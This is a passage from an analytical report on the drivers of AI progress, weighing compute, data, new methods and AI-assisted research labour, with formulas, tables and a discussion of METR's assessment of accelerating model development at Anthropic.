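or very roughly $12 million to $25 million at the rental prices used earlier. If the second model did nearly as well on factual knowledge and hand-graded work, a text shortage would mostly be an added expense. The lab could then have the second model write the training text for a third, and the third for a fourth, to see whether collapse appears after several generations.

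To test whether practice tasks from some occupations improve a model's work in others, a lab could give two copies of a model the same amount of reinforcement learning, one on tasks from 20 occupations and the other on tasks from all of them except insurance. Experienced insurance staff would then grade both copies' insurance work without knowing which copy produced it. If the copies did equally well, a few good collections of tasks might be enough for most office work. If the copy without insurance practice did much worse, labs would have to build tasks and graders for one occupation after another, and how quickly they could do this would limit progress outside mathematics and programming.

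## Have the gains come from scale, better data or new methods?

Since 2019 the labs have used more compute, better data and better methods, often all in the same model. People who disagree about whether compute, data or ideas are the bottleneck can therefore cite the same progress as evidence. To separate the causes, researchers first estimate software progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, and then ask where it came from.

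The split between hardware and software depends heavily on that first estimate. With training compute growing about fivefold a year, threefold software progress makes effective compute grow 15-fold. Hardware's share of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, is

log 5 ÷ log 15 ≈ 59%.

If software progress is tenfold a year, hardware's share falls to 41%. Both rates are within the range of current estimates.

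### Two ways to measure software progress

The simpler method is to pick a capability level and track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two models used about the same training compute, but the newer one does much better on the MMLU exam. Judging by how MMLU scores rose with compute in older GPT models, the improvement was equivalent to multiplying training compute by two to five each year. Over five years, that compounds to a gain of between 32-fold and about 3,000-fold.

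This method often relies on only a few models, so one unusual model can ruin the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly, with around a fifth of the training compute. Taken as the rate of progress, that is a fivefold efficiency gain in one month, which compounds to about 240 million-fold in a year (5¹²). More likely, OpenAI already had more efficient methods than xAI.

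The other method fits a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks to give each of 179 models a single capability score. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is how much capability rises with compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they needed models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would need

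e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 5.9

times as much of it, so software progress is about sixfold a year.

The weak point is k, which comes from only 12 models. The estimate is fourfold progress a year using only the Llama 2 models and 20-fold using only the Llama 3.1 models. The formula also assumes that better software saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, an assumption Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test.

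### Why the estimates disagree

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applied the simpler method to models from 2023 to 2025. The median across capability levels was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was about 60-fold.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
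|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Besiroglu's 2024 study | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, statistical model | Leading models, mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, simpler method | The same collection of models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI, overall judgment | Models catching up, including post-training | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

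The older threefold figure leaves out post-training and stops in 2023, before reasoning models. On some benchmarks, early reasoning models alone brought a gain equivalent to using about ten times the compute. MIRI's figure is higher partly because it measures how quickly developers can reproduce a capability that someone else has already reached. Unlike a lab trying to reach a new level, these developers can distil the earlier model and know the goal is achievable.

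Benchmarks probably inflate all the recent figures, because developers increasingly train models to do well on them. Even the threefold figure may be too high. It is based on the assumption that all labs have equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could cut the growth rate to as little as a ninth, which would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 13%.

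Ho, who worked on several of these estimates, puts an 80% chance on the 2-to-50 range but says the guess might change from day to day. Ho also doubts that better algorithms alone could explain progress this fast. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly progress would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

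### Methods that pay off at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* looked for the missing gains by experiment. The researchers, mostly at MIT, took a small modern transformer and replaced its newer components with older ones. Most replacements made little difference. For one group of four components, multiplying the separate effects suggested a 3.4-fold gain in efficiency, but replacing all four together showed only a 1.3-fold gain. Combining the gains that inventors report for their own methods will therefore overstate progress.

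They then compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. It needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The gap widens because the transformer makes better use of extra compute. The part of the error that training can remove fell in proportion to compute^−0.093 for the transformer and compute^−0.067 for the LSTM. The compute an LSTM needs therefore grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093 ÷ 0.067 ≈ 1.39, which gives

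efficiency gap ≈ 6.3 × (transformer compute ÷ 10¹⁵)^0.39.

At 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP the formula gives 24, close to the measured 26. At 10²³ FLOP it gives about 8,000.

The paper's extrapolation to 10²³ FLOP gives a total gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM. The switch to transformers accounts for 846-fold and the Chinchilla rule for nearly tenfold. The mistake that the Chinchilla rule corrected wasted more compute as models grew. Everything else, including mixture-of-experts designs, adds only about 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule make up 91% of the gain.

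Most of the apparently steady progress in methods could therefore come from two inventions whose advantage grew as labs bought more chips. The apparent rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers gets about 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but shows no yearly progress when compared with ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays at twofold.

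The biggest weakness is the extrapolation to 10²³ FLOP, at least five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest transformer runs about 10¹⁸. Over that distance, small changes in the slopes greatly change the result. An early version of the paper put the total gain by 2023 at 6,930-fold, and a revised version puts it at 3,360-fold. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% larger or smaller, that figure could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent much less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, so poor settings may explain part of the gap.

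The paper may understate how much depends on scale in at least one case, because it treats the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. Their estimates of its size differ widely, from sevenfold at 10²² FLOP in one to 20-fold at only 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

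### The case for better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Labs were also spending heavily on data, and two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

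Millidge admits offering no detailed evidence. The Qwen comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because Qwen3's training set was bigger as well as better. As a cleaner test, Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports a small-scale comparison of gains from better data and new methods. The team took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

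Multiplying those figures gives 44, but using the 2025 data and recipe together had the same effect as only about 15 times as much compute, or a gain of 1.57 times a year. The separate savings therefore overlap, and nobody can divide the total neatly between data and methods.

A cheap copy of GPT-2 offers a rough check. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Steven Byrnes suggests a breakdown in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026):

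6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better methods) × 2.5 (more efficient code) × 8 (better data) = 600.

The total is based on actual costs, but the split is mostly educated guesswork. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold over seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

#### Doubts about the numbers

A 12-fold gain over six years is about 1.5-fold a year, far below Ho's best guess of tenfold. Synthetic data and distillation, which the podcast's team didn't test, might explain some of the difference. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. But that 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so some apparent progress in data really comes from compute used on another model. Ho points out that studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress.

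Careful filtering may matter less in large runs. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained models on pairs of images and text. In short runs, the models did best on only the top 10% to 20% of the data. In runs 20 times longer, that filter hurt performance because the models kept seeing the same examples. According to Forethought, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

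The choice of benchmark also matters. In the podcast's experiment, models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, patents and code, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so a coding test might have ranked the two datasets differently.

The experiments on scale and on data conflict less than their headline results suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared models trained on the same web text by how well they predicted more of it, so it could not detect gains from better data. Alex Fogelson, one of its authors, has said the team doesn't claim to explain improvements in capabilities more broadly. The podcast's team used small training runs, in which methods that depend on scale have little effect. Scale and better data probably each explain part of the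 gains. Ho thinks better data is the stronger explanation for recent progress, because models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute.

### How much new methods added

Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, ordinary improvements to the design and training of models seem to have added little. The MIT-led team found a gain of about 2.5-fold from these improvements, and the podcast's team found 3.7-fold. Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, guesses that the gain has been less than tenfold since 2018.

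Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a much higher figure in 2025, "maybe ~4x/year". Over seven years that rate would compound to about a 16,000-fold gain, although Amodei was describing the current pace and thought it had sped up. Byrnes suspects double counting. If a lab buys more chips, its software may at first use them less efficiently, and engineers then work to restore the old efficiency. Counting that repair as software progress and the new chips as compute growth counts part of the gain twice. But Amodei knows about Anthropic's unpublished methods, which outside experiments can't include.

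Reasoning models are the best recent example of a new method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that they brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. According to Epoch AI, they were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. Labs also increased inference compute and reinforcement learning over the same few months, so the new method doesn't explain the whole gain. The method probably also depends on scale and data, since small models may succeed at too few practice tasks to learn from them.

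AI systems might be speeding up the search for methods, as Anthropic reports of its own research. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined two public contests in which people try to reach a fixed result with less and less training, for example on an image-recognition task called CIFAR-10. It found no clear change in the rate of improvement, although some entries used AI, and METR calls this a puzzle.

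### Chips, data or researchers

The LSTM results support giving researchers plenty of compute for experiments, because small trials can miss methods like the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. They are a weaker argument for buying chips to make a lab's methods more efficient. Every leading lab already uses transformers, so buying ten times the compute gives a lab no efficiency gain beyond the added compute, even though it widens the transformer's lead over an LSTM.

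If better data is the main source of progress, a lab should spend more on collecting, filtering and testing it. Suppose a lab plans a $100 million training run using two-year-old data and methods. At the podcast's yearly rates, updating the data would help as much as using 1.51² ≈ 2.3 times the compute, which would cost another $130 million. Updating the methods would help as much as using 1.24² ≈ 1.5 times the compute, which would cost another $54 million. Both upgrades use public material, so they would probably cost much less than the chips. However, the data figure is probably too high for a run this large, because filtering seems to help large models less.

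A lab that believes the next big gain will come from a new method like reasoning training should put more money into researchers. That is riskier, since advances that large seem to be rare and rivals can copy them.

### If compute stopped growing

Forethought uses the LSTM results to estimate how much slower software progress would have been without the growth in compute. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP from 2017 to 2025, efficiency would have risen 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, doubling every 13 months instead of every seven. Most of that smaller gain would have come from the transformer. By the formula above, the transformer's advantage at that scale is about 93-fold, which leaves less than a twofold gain from everything else in eight years.

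That suggests software progress would slow sharply if compute stopped growing. But Forethought also argues that if large runs make new kinds of methods worthwhile, today's labs may have many left to find, because few researchers have worked at this scale for long. Freezing compute at today's level would then slow progress less than freezing it in 2017 would have.

Data could keep improving for a while. The podcast's 1.5-fold yearly gain came at a fixed amount of compute, but most of its text collections were selected from the same crawled web pages, and developers can improve such a selection only so far. Labs could still build new reinforcement learning environments, but they would lose one source of better synthetic text because nobody would be training larger models to generate it.

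Redwood Research expected a slowdown in compute to slow AI progress after a lag of perhaps two or three years.

These estimates also affect how long a legal limit on training compute would work. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and would also restrict AI research, on the assumption that software progress is threefold a year. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a model that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP could be trained under the cap after 27 months, or after 43 months if it halves every 13 months.

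### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The simplest test of the LSTM result is to train a larger LSTM. If the fitted slopes hold, a transformer should need about 180 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10²¹ FLOP. A much smaller gap would undermine the extrapolation to frontier models. At the rental prices used earlier, the LSTM run would cost a few thousand dollars. The full cost would probably be several times higher, because LSTMs use modern chips inefficiently and researchers would need to try many settings.

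A lab could also repeat the podcast's experiment with 1,000 times as much compute. Pairing seven years of recipes with seven years of data would take 49 runs, which at 10²² FLOP each would cost roughly $650,000 to $1.4 million in total, before tuning. The team should measure prediction error on several kinds of text and scores on harder tests, including coding. If the gain from newer recipes grew much faster than the gain from newer data, that would support the explanation based on scale.

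In these larger runs, the effect of a dataset's size would be harder to separate from the effect of its quality. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10²² FLOP needs about 180 billion tokens, but OpenWebText has about 9 billion, so the model would have to train on it 20 times. The team could limit every collection to 9 billion tokens in one set of runs and use the full collections in another. Comparing collections within the first set would show the effect of better text, and comparing the two sets would show the effect of more text.

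Neither experiment covers reinforcement learning, the source of many recent gains. To test it, a lab could train the same pretrained models, at several sizes, with its 2024 and 2026 methods, giving each method the same compute and trying it on both old and new practice tasks. The labs may already know the answer, but outsiders can't easily run this test because labs keep their best methods and tasks secret.

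## Can more research labour make up for scarce computing power?

A lab short of chips for experiments could hire more researchers, or have AI systems do researchers' work, and hope that better thinking makes up for fewer experiments. In 2025, whether this would work was mostly a theoretical question. By the autumn of 2026, AI was doing so much of the coding at Anthropic that outside analysts could look for evidence in the company's record. They disagree about how much of Anthropic's faster progress came from the extra labour and how much came from extra computing power that the labour made worth buying.

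### One formula for two inputs

Economists use production functions, formulas that give output from inputs. A common one for AI research, if labour and experiment compute count equally, is

research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

"Labour" is research work by people or AI systems. Labour and computing power are both measured as multiples of today's level, so research output starts at 1. In the simplest version, doubling research output doubles the speed of software progress.

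The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a lab that wants the most research for its money will raise its ratio of compute to labour by about σ per cent. At σ = 1 the formula reduces to √compute × √labour, a Cobb-Douglas function.

Suppose a lab gets ten times the labour but no more compute. At an elasticity of 1, its output rises by a factor of √10 ≈ 3.2. At 0.5, ρ is −1 and

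output = 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/10) ≈ 1.8.

Adding labour shrinks the second term, but the first stays at ½, so output can never pass 2.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |

The rows have fairly similar values at ten times the labour and very different ones beyond that. A lab's experience with a modest speedup is therefore a poor guide to what millions of AI researchers could do on the same chips.

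### Estimates from what labs bought

In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data covered 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If labs buy much more compute per researcher when it gets cheaper, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute for each other.

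Their first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58. At that value, halving the relative price of compute leads a lab to use 2^2.58 ≈ 6 times as much compute per researcher. An elasticity this high would mean that labour could replace compute fairly easily, and a shortage of chips would not hold research back for long.

The second estimate uses the number of experiments instead of raw compute. To learn something about a frontier model, researchers may have to run experiments at a certain fraction of that model's size. Final training runs grew so fast that an experiment at, say, a hundredth of their scale became more expensive, even though each operation became cheaper. Labs paid for these experiments anyway and didn't replace them with researchers. The resulting elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the margin of error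 includes zero, which would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

The two results are opposite because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Whitfill and Wu preferred the second version but gave it limited weight. They had no research compute figures for most labs and years, so they multiplied each lab's training compute by a fixed ratio based on OpenAI's 2024 spending. This effectively assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the estimate can hardly show how that number responds to price.

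The prices are also doubtful, because labs got some of their compute through partnerships with investors and paid staff largely in shares that later became far more valuable. The data cover only four companies for a few years each, so they can't rule out either a severe bottleneck or almost none.

### More ideas than chips to test them

The argument that compute must hold research back is that researchers need it to test their ideas. Someone can think of a new training method in an afternoon but can't know whether it works until they have trained a model with it. If a lab has ten times as many ideas and the same number of chips, most of the ideas have to wait to be tested. Small trials help only partly, because some of the best methods show their full advantage only at scale, as the comparison of transformers with LSTMs suggested.

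Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has examined this argument in detail and doubts that scarce computing power would stop research from running ten times faster. One reason is that more labour can improve the choice of experiments. A team that runs the three most promising trials may learn more than one that runs thirty guesses. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, surveyed AI researchers on how much this skill matters. The central estimate was that software would progress 3.7 times as fast with the best human judgement about what to try as with the median researcher's. This estimate rests on opinion, and the forecasters themselves wanted a proper experiment.

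Labour can also make experiments smaller. If researchers can predict a method's full-scale effect from a trial that uses a thousandth of the compute, they can run a thousand trials with the compute for one full-sized run. Better code further reduces the compute each trial needs. How much this helps depends on how many important methods can be judged from small trials, which nobody has measured well.

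#### Does the formula fit the past?

Other doubts concern the formula itself. Compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, according to one of Davidson's critics, while research labour grew by only three or four. Suppose the two inputs are in balance today, with an elasticity of 0.5 and a thousandfold growth in labour. The formula then gives

output in 2012 = 1 ÷ (½ × 10⁸ + ½ × 10³).

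It is hard to believe that doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have raised output by only about 0.0005%, because researchers were working out how to train deep networks during that period.

Davidson accepted this objection to the simple formula and concluded that its elasticity should be above about 0.83, where the ceiling is a factor of 32. But the objection is weaker if near-frontier experiments are the scarce input. Their number has probably changed little in a decade, because labs expanded their training runs at least as fast as their total compute.

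The critic also imagined a company with OpenAI's chips but a staff who think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Such a company would surely make much slower progress, perhaps ten times slower. It would then be a strange coincidence if the benefit of faster and better researchers stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's present staff.

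Davidson replied that the slow company wouldn't have time to use all its chips, whereas real researchers keep asking for more. The thought experiment still seems strong, because requests for more chips are weak evidence of a bottleneck. But although it supports the view that extra labour helps, it doesn't show how much.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's record is better evidence than thought experiments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether the company was improving its models faster than before and whether AI was the reason. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic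 Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It included models that Anthropic had never released, dating each from when most employees could use it. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that the company made as much progress in a year as "between October 2023 and October 2025".

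The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the error in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

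Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

#### How much AI contributed

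METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. For now, most of the extra labour comes from people working faster with AI, so it is hard to say how much of the work AI is doing.

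Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including measures of software progress and details of bottlenecks. The company argued that these details could help other developers make faster progress. That is plausible, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment from the companies it studies, but it needs their permission for access. It also disclosed that one team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it.

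The public data also fit another explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous author points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with that. Anthropic's progress showed no such change until late 2025, so the company may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. This would also help explain why the acceleration looks smaller when measured across all developers.

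METR attributed most of the current speedup to AI assistance even after seeing internal data on reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist had not seen, which is a reason to take its guess seriously. But the evidence that Anthropic sped up is much stronger than the public evidence about why it did.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Doubling the pace of progress requires researchers to work more than twice as fast, because labour is only one of the inputs. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold labour speedup as one where Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI help or to lose all of it and have every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes.

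Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated Anthropic's speedup from its output of code. In the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives

labour speedup = 8^½ ≈ 2.8.

This estimate depends little on how well code can replace other work. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, researchers would move most of their time to other work, leaving 17% for coding. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they would have to write it 23 times as fast. At an elasticity of 2, they would spend 83% of their time coding and write code less than five times as fast as before. The overall speedup is between 2.75 and 2.91 in both cases.

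Code quality matters more. AI may speed up routine code more than important code, and it may use more lines to do the same thing. Adjusting for both lowers Kwa's range to about 1.8 to 2.1, though Kwa's central estimate is around 2.5. Others at METR disagree with the modelling.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from METR's result and reaches a much higher figure. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

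The first step separates software progress from training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to supply the whole acceleration. With fivefold yearly growth in training compute and tenfold software progress, software supplies 59% of the growth in effective compute. To double the total without any help from hardware, it must speed up by a factor of

1 + 1 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 2.7.

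Cotra gets about 2.5 to 3 and widens the range to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused all of the speedup.

If labour and experiment compute contribute equally to research output, and experiment compute keeps following its earlier trend, output rises with the square root of labour. Making software progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, the labour speedup is now perhaps tenfold, but warns that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

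In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. That is close to Cotra's figure, but they voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about that much.

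Cotra's second step depends on the elasticity. These are the labour speedups needed if experiment compute doesn't rise above its old path:

| Elasticity | For twice the software progress | For three times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 5 | 22 |
| 0.83 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough. So if AI labour did more than double the pace of software progress, either labour can replace experiments fairly well or Anthropic also ran more experiments.

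### Credit for the extra experiments

Karthik Tadepalli argues for the second possibility. A company whose researchers can suddenly test many more ideas has a good reason to buy more chips for testing them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive, and the company responds by buying four times as much experiment compute. The extra labour multiplies progress by 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1 and the extra compute by 4^0.45 ≈ 1.9, for a total of 4. On a logarithmic scale, labour gets 55% of the credit. Applying that to METR's 80% gives

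0.8 × 0.55 = 44%,

so AI's own share falls below half.

Cotra and Tadepalli use almost the same formula but make different assumptions about experiment compute. Cotra assumes that it kept growing as before, while Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic increased it in step with the help from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but this doesn't show which assumption is right, because labs use most of their research compute for experiments.

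The implied labour speedup depends heavily on the assumption. To make software progress 2.7 times as fast, Cotra's second step requires 2.7² ≈ 7 times the labour. Under Tadepalli's assumption, 2.7 times the labour is enough, along with 2.7 times as much experiment compute as the old trend would have supplied. This labour figure is close to the 2.5 that Kwa estimated from code. However, Kwa's estimate is for the spring, before the latest models, and leaves out help with work other than coding. Neither assumption accounts for easy ideas running out faster, which would raise the labour needed.

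We can't tell from public spending figures which explanation is right. Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly six times its quarterly average for 2025, but much of the increase went to serving customers. Anthropic's compute was also growing fast before progress sped up, so only growth above that earlier trend can explain the acceleration.

Tadepalli's calculation has its own weakness, because it assumes each additional chip costs the same as the last. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, Tadepalli estimates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an extra unit of compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Anthropic did pay a premium for short-term compute in 2026, so it probably bought less experiment compute than the calculation assumes, which would put AI's share above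 44%.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI gave researchers more to test, then none of the acceleration would have happened without AI, and METR could reasonably credit AI with most of it. Tadepalli's split is more useful for predicting the effect of a government cap on experiment compute. In the example above, capping compute at its old trend would reduce the gain from fourfold to about twofold.

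### Research that more workers can't speed up

Cotra's tenfold speedup is as if every researcher at Anthropic lived through ten days for each day outside. Having ten times as many researchers would normally achieve less, because some steps have to wait for others. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speedup however many people it hired.

In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes. The copies would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

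Waiting for experiments can quickly limit how much faster researchers speed up a project. In a hypothetical 100-day project, researchers spend 70 days thinking and coding, and 30 waiting for a series of experiments in which each depends on the last. If AI makes the researchers ten times as fast, the 70 days become 7 and the project takes 37 days, a speedup of 2.7. Infinitely fast researchers would still need 30 days, for a speedup of 3.3.

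More chips speed up a research project only if they make each experiment finish sooner. Otherwise the lab can run other projects at the same time, but it can't start the later steps of the first one any earlier. Economists often model this limit by raising research output to a power below 1. At a power of 0.7, for example, ten times the research output gives only about five times the progress (10^0.7 ≈ 5).

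Davidson agrees that running experiments one after another will slow research somewhat but doubts that it sets a hard limit. In other sciences, nobody has found a point beyond which more research effort is useless. AI researchers can also redesign experiments to take less time or answer more questions at once.

#### When better AI supplies the labour

AI labour differs from human labour because better software makes the AI researchers themselves more capable or cheaper to run. Software progress could then supply the labour for further progress, even on a fixed stock of chips. To estimate whether this loop would sustain itself, Ho and Whitfill compared software progress with the growth of research inputs at OpenAI after 2022.

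They assumed threefold software progress a year, while experiment compute grew about 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. In natural logarithms, those rates are 1.1, 1.3 and 0.85. Giving compute a weight of 0.67, based on its share of spending, they get

returns to research = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

Doubling all the research inputs therefore slightly less than doubles the software's efficiency. If compute stays fixed and only labour grows, the returns fall to 0.33 × 0.96 ≈ 0.32. The loop accelerates only if returns are above 1. In both cases they are below 1, so each round of improvement leads to a smaller one and the loop fades.

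The result depends heavily on two uncertain numbers:

| Yearly software progress | Compute weight of 0.67 | Compute weight of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 10-fold | 0.66 | 1.20 |

The loop sustains itself with tenfold software progress and the compute weight that Greenblatt uses, but not with either of the lower assumptions about labour or software. The calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 1. A lower elasticity would make compute a harder limit as AI labour grew.

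*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to Anthropic accelerating further over the next year. That doesn't show that more research labour can make up for scarce compute, because Anthropic can keep buying chips during that year. To test whether AI progress can sustain itself without more compute, a lab would need to hold its experiment compute constant while improving the AI systems that do its research.

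### What remains scarce

In 2025 Meta's offers of more than $100 million suggested that AI talent was scarce, but they were made to a small number of people. Anthropic's experience a year later supports the narrower reading that the scarcity was limited to a few people. Anthropic needs far fewer hours of human work to turn an idea into an experiment, so a general shortage of people who can write and run the code has become a weaker explanation for slow progress. One of its researchers told METR that the staff were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", as quoted by Barlark.

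"Ideas" still includes a lot of human work. The AI systems METR studied couldn't yet handle the most important parts of training alone, and at least one employee thought hiring had sped up the company more than AI had. An AI system that could choose experiments as well as the best researchers would remove much of this shortage too, but METR's public evidence doesn't show that Anthropic has one.

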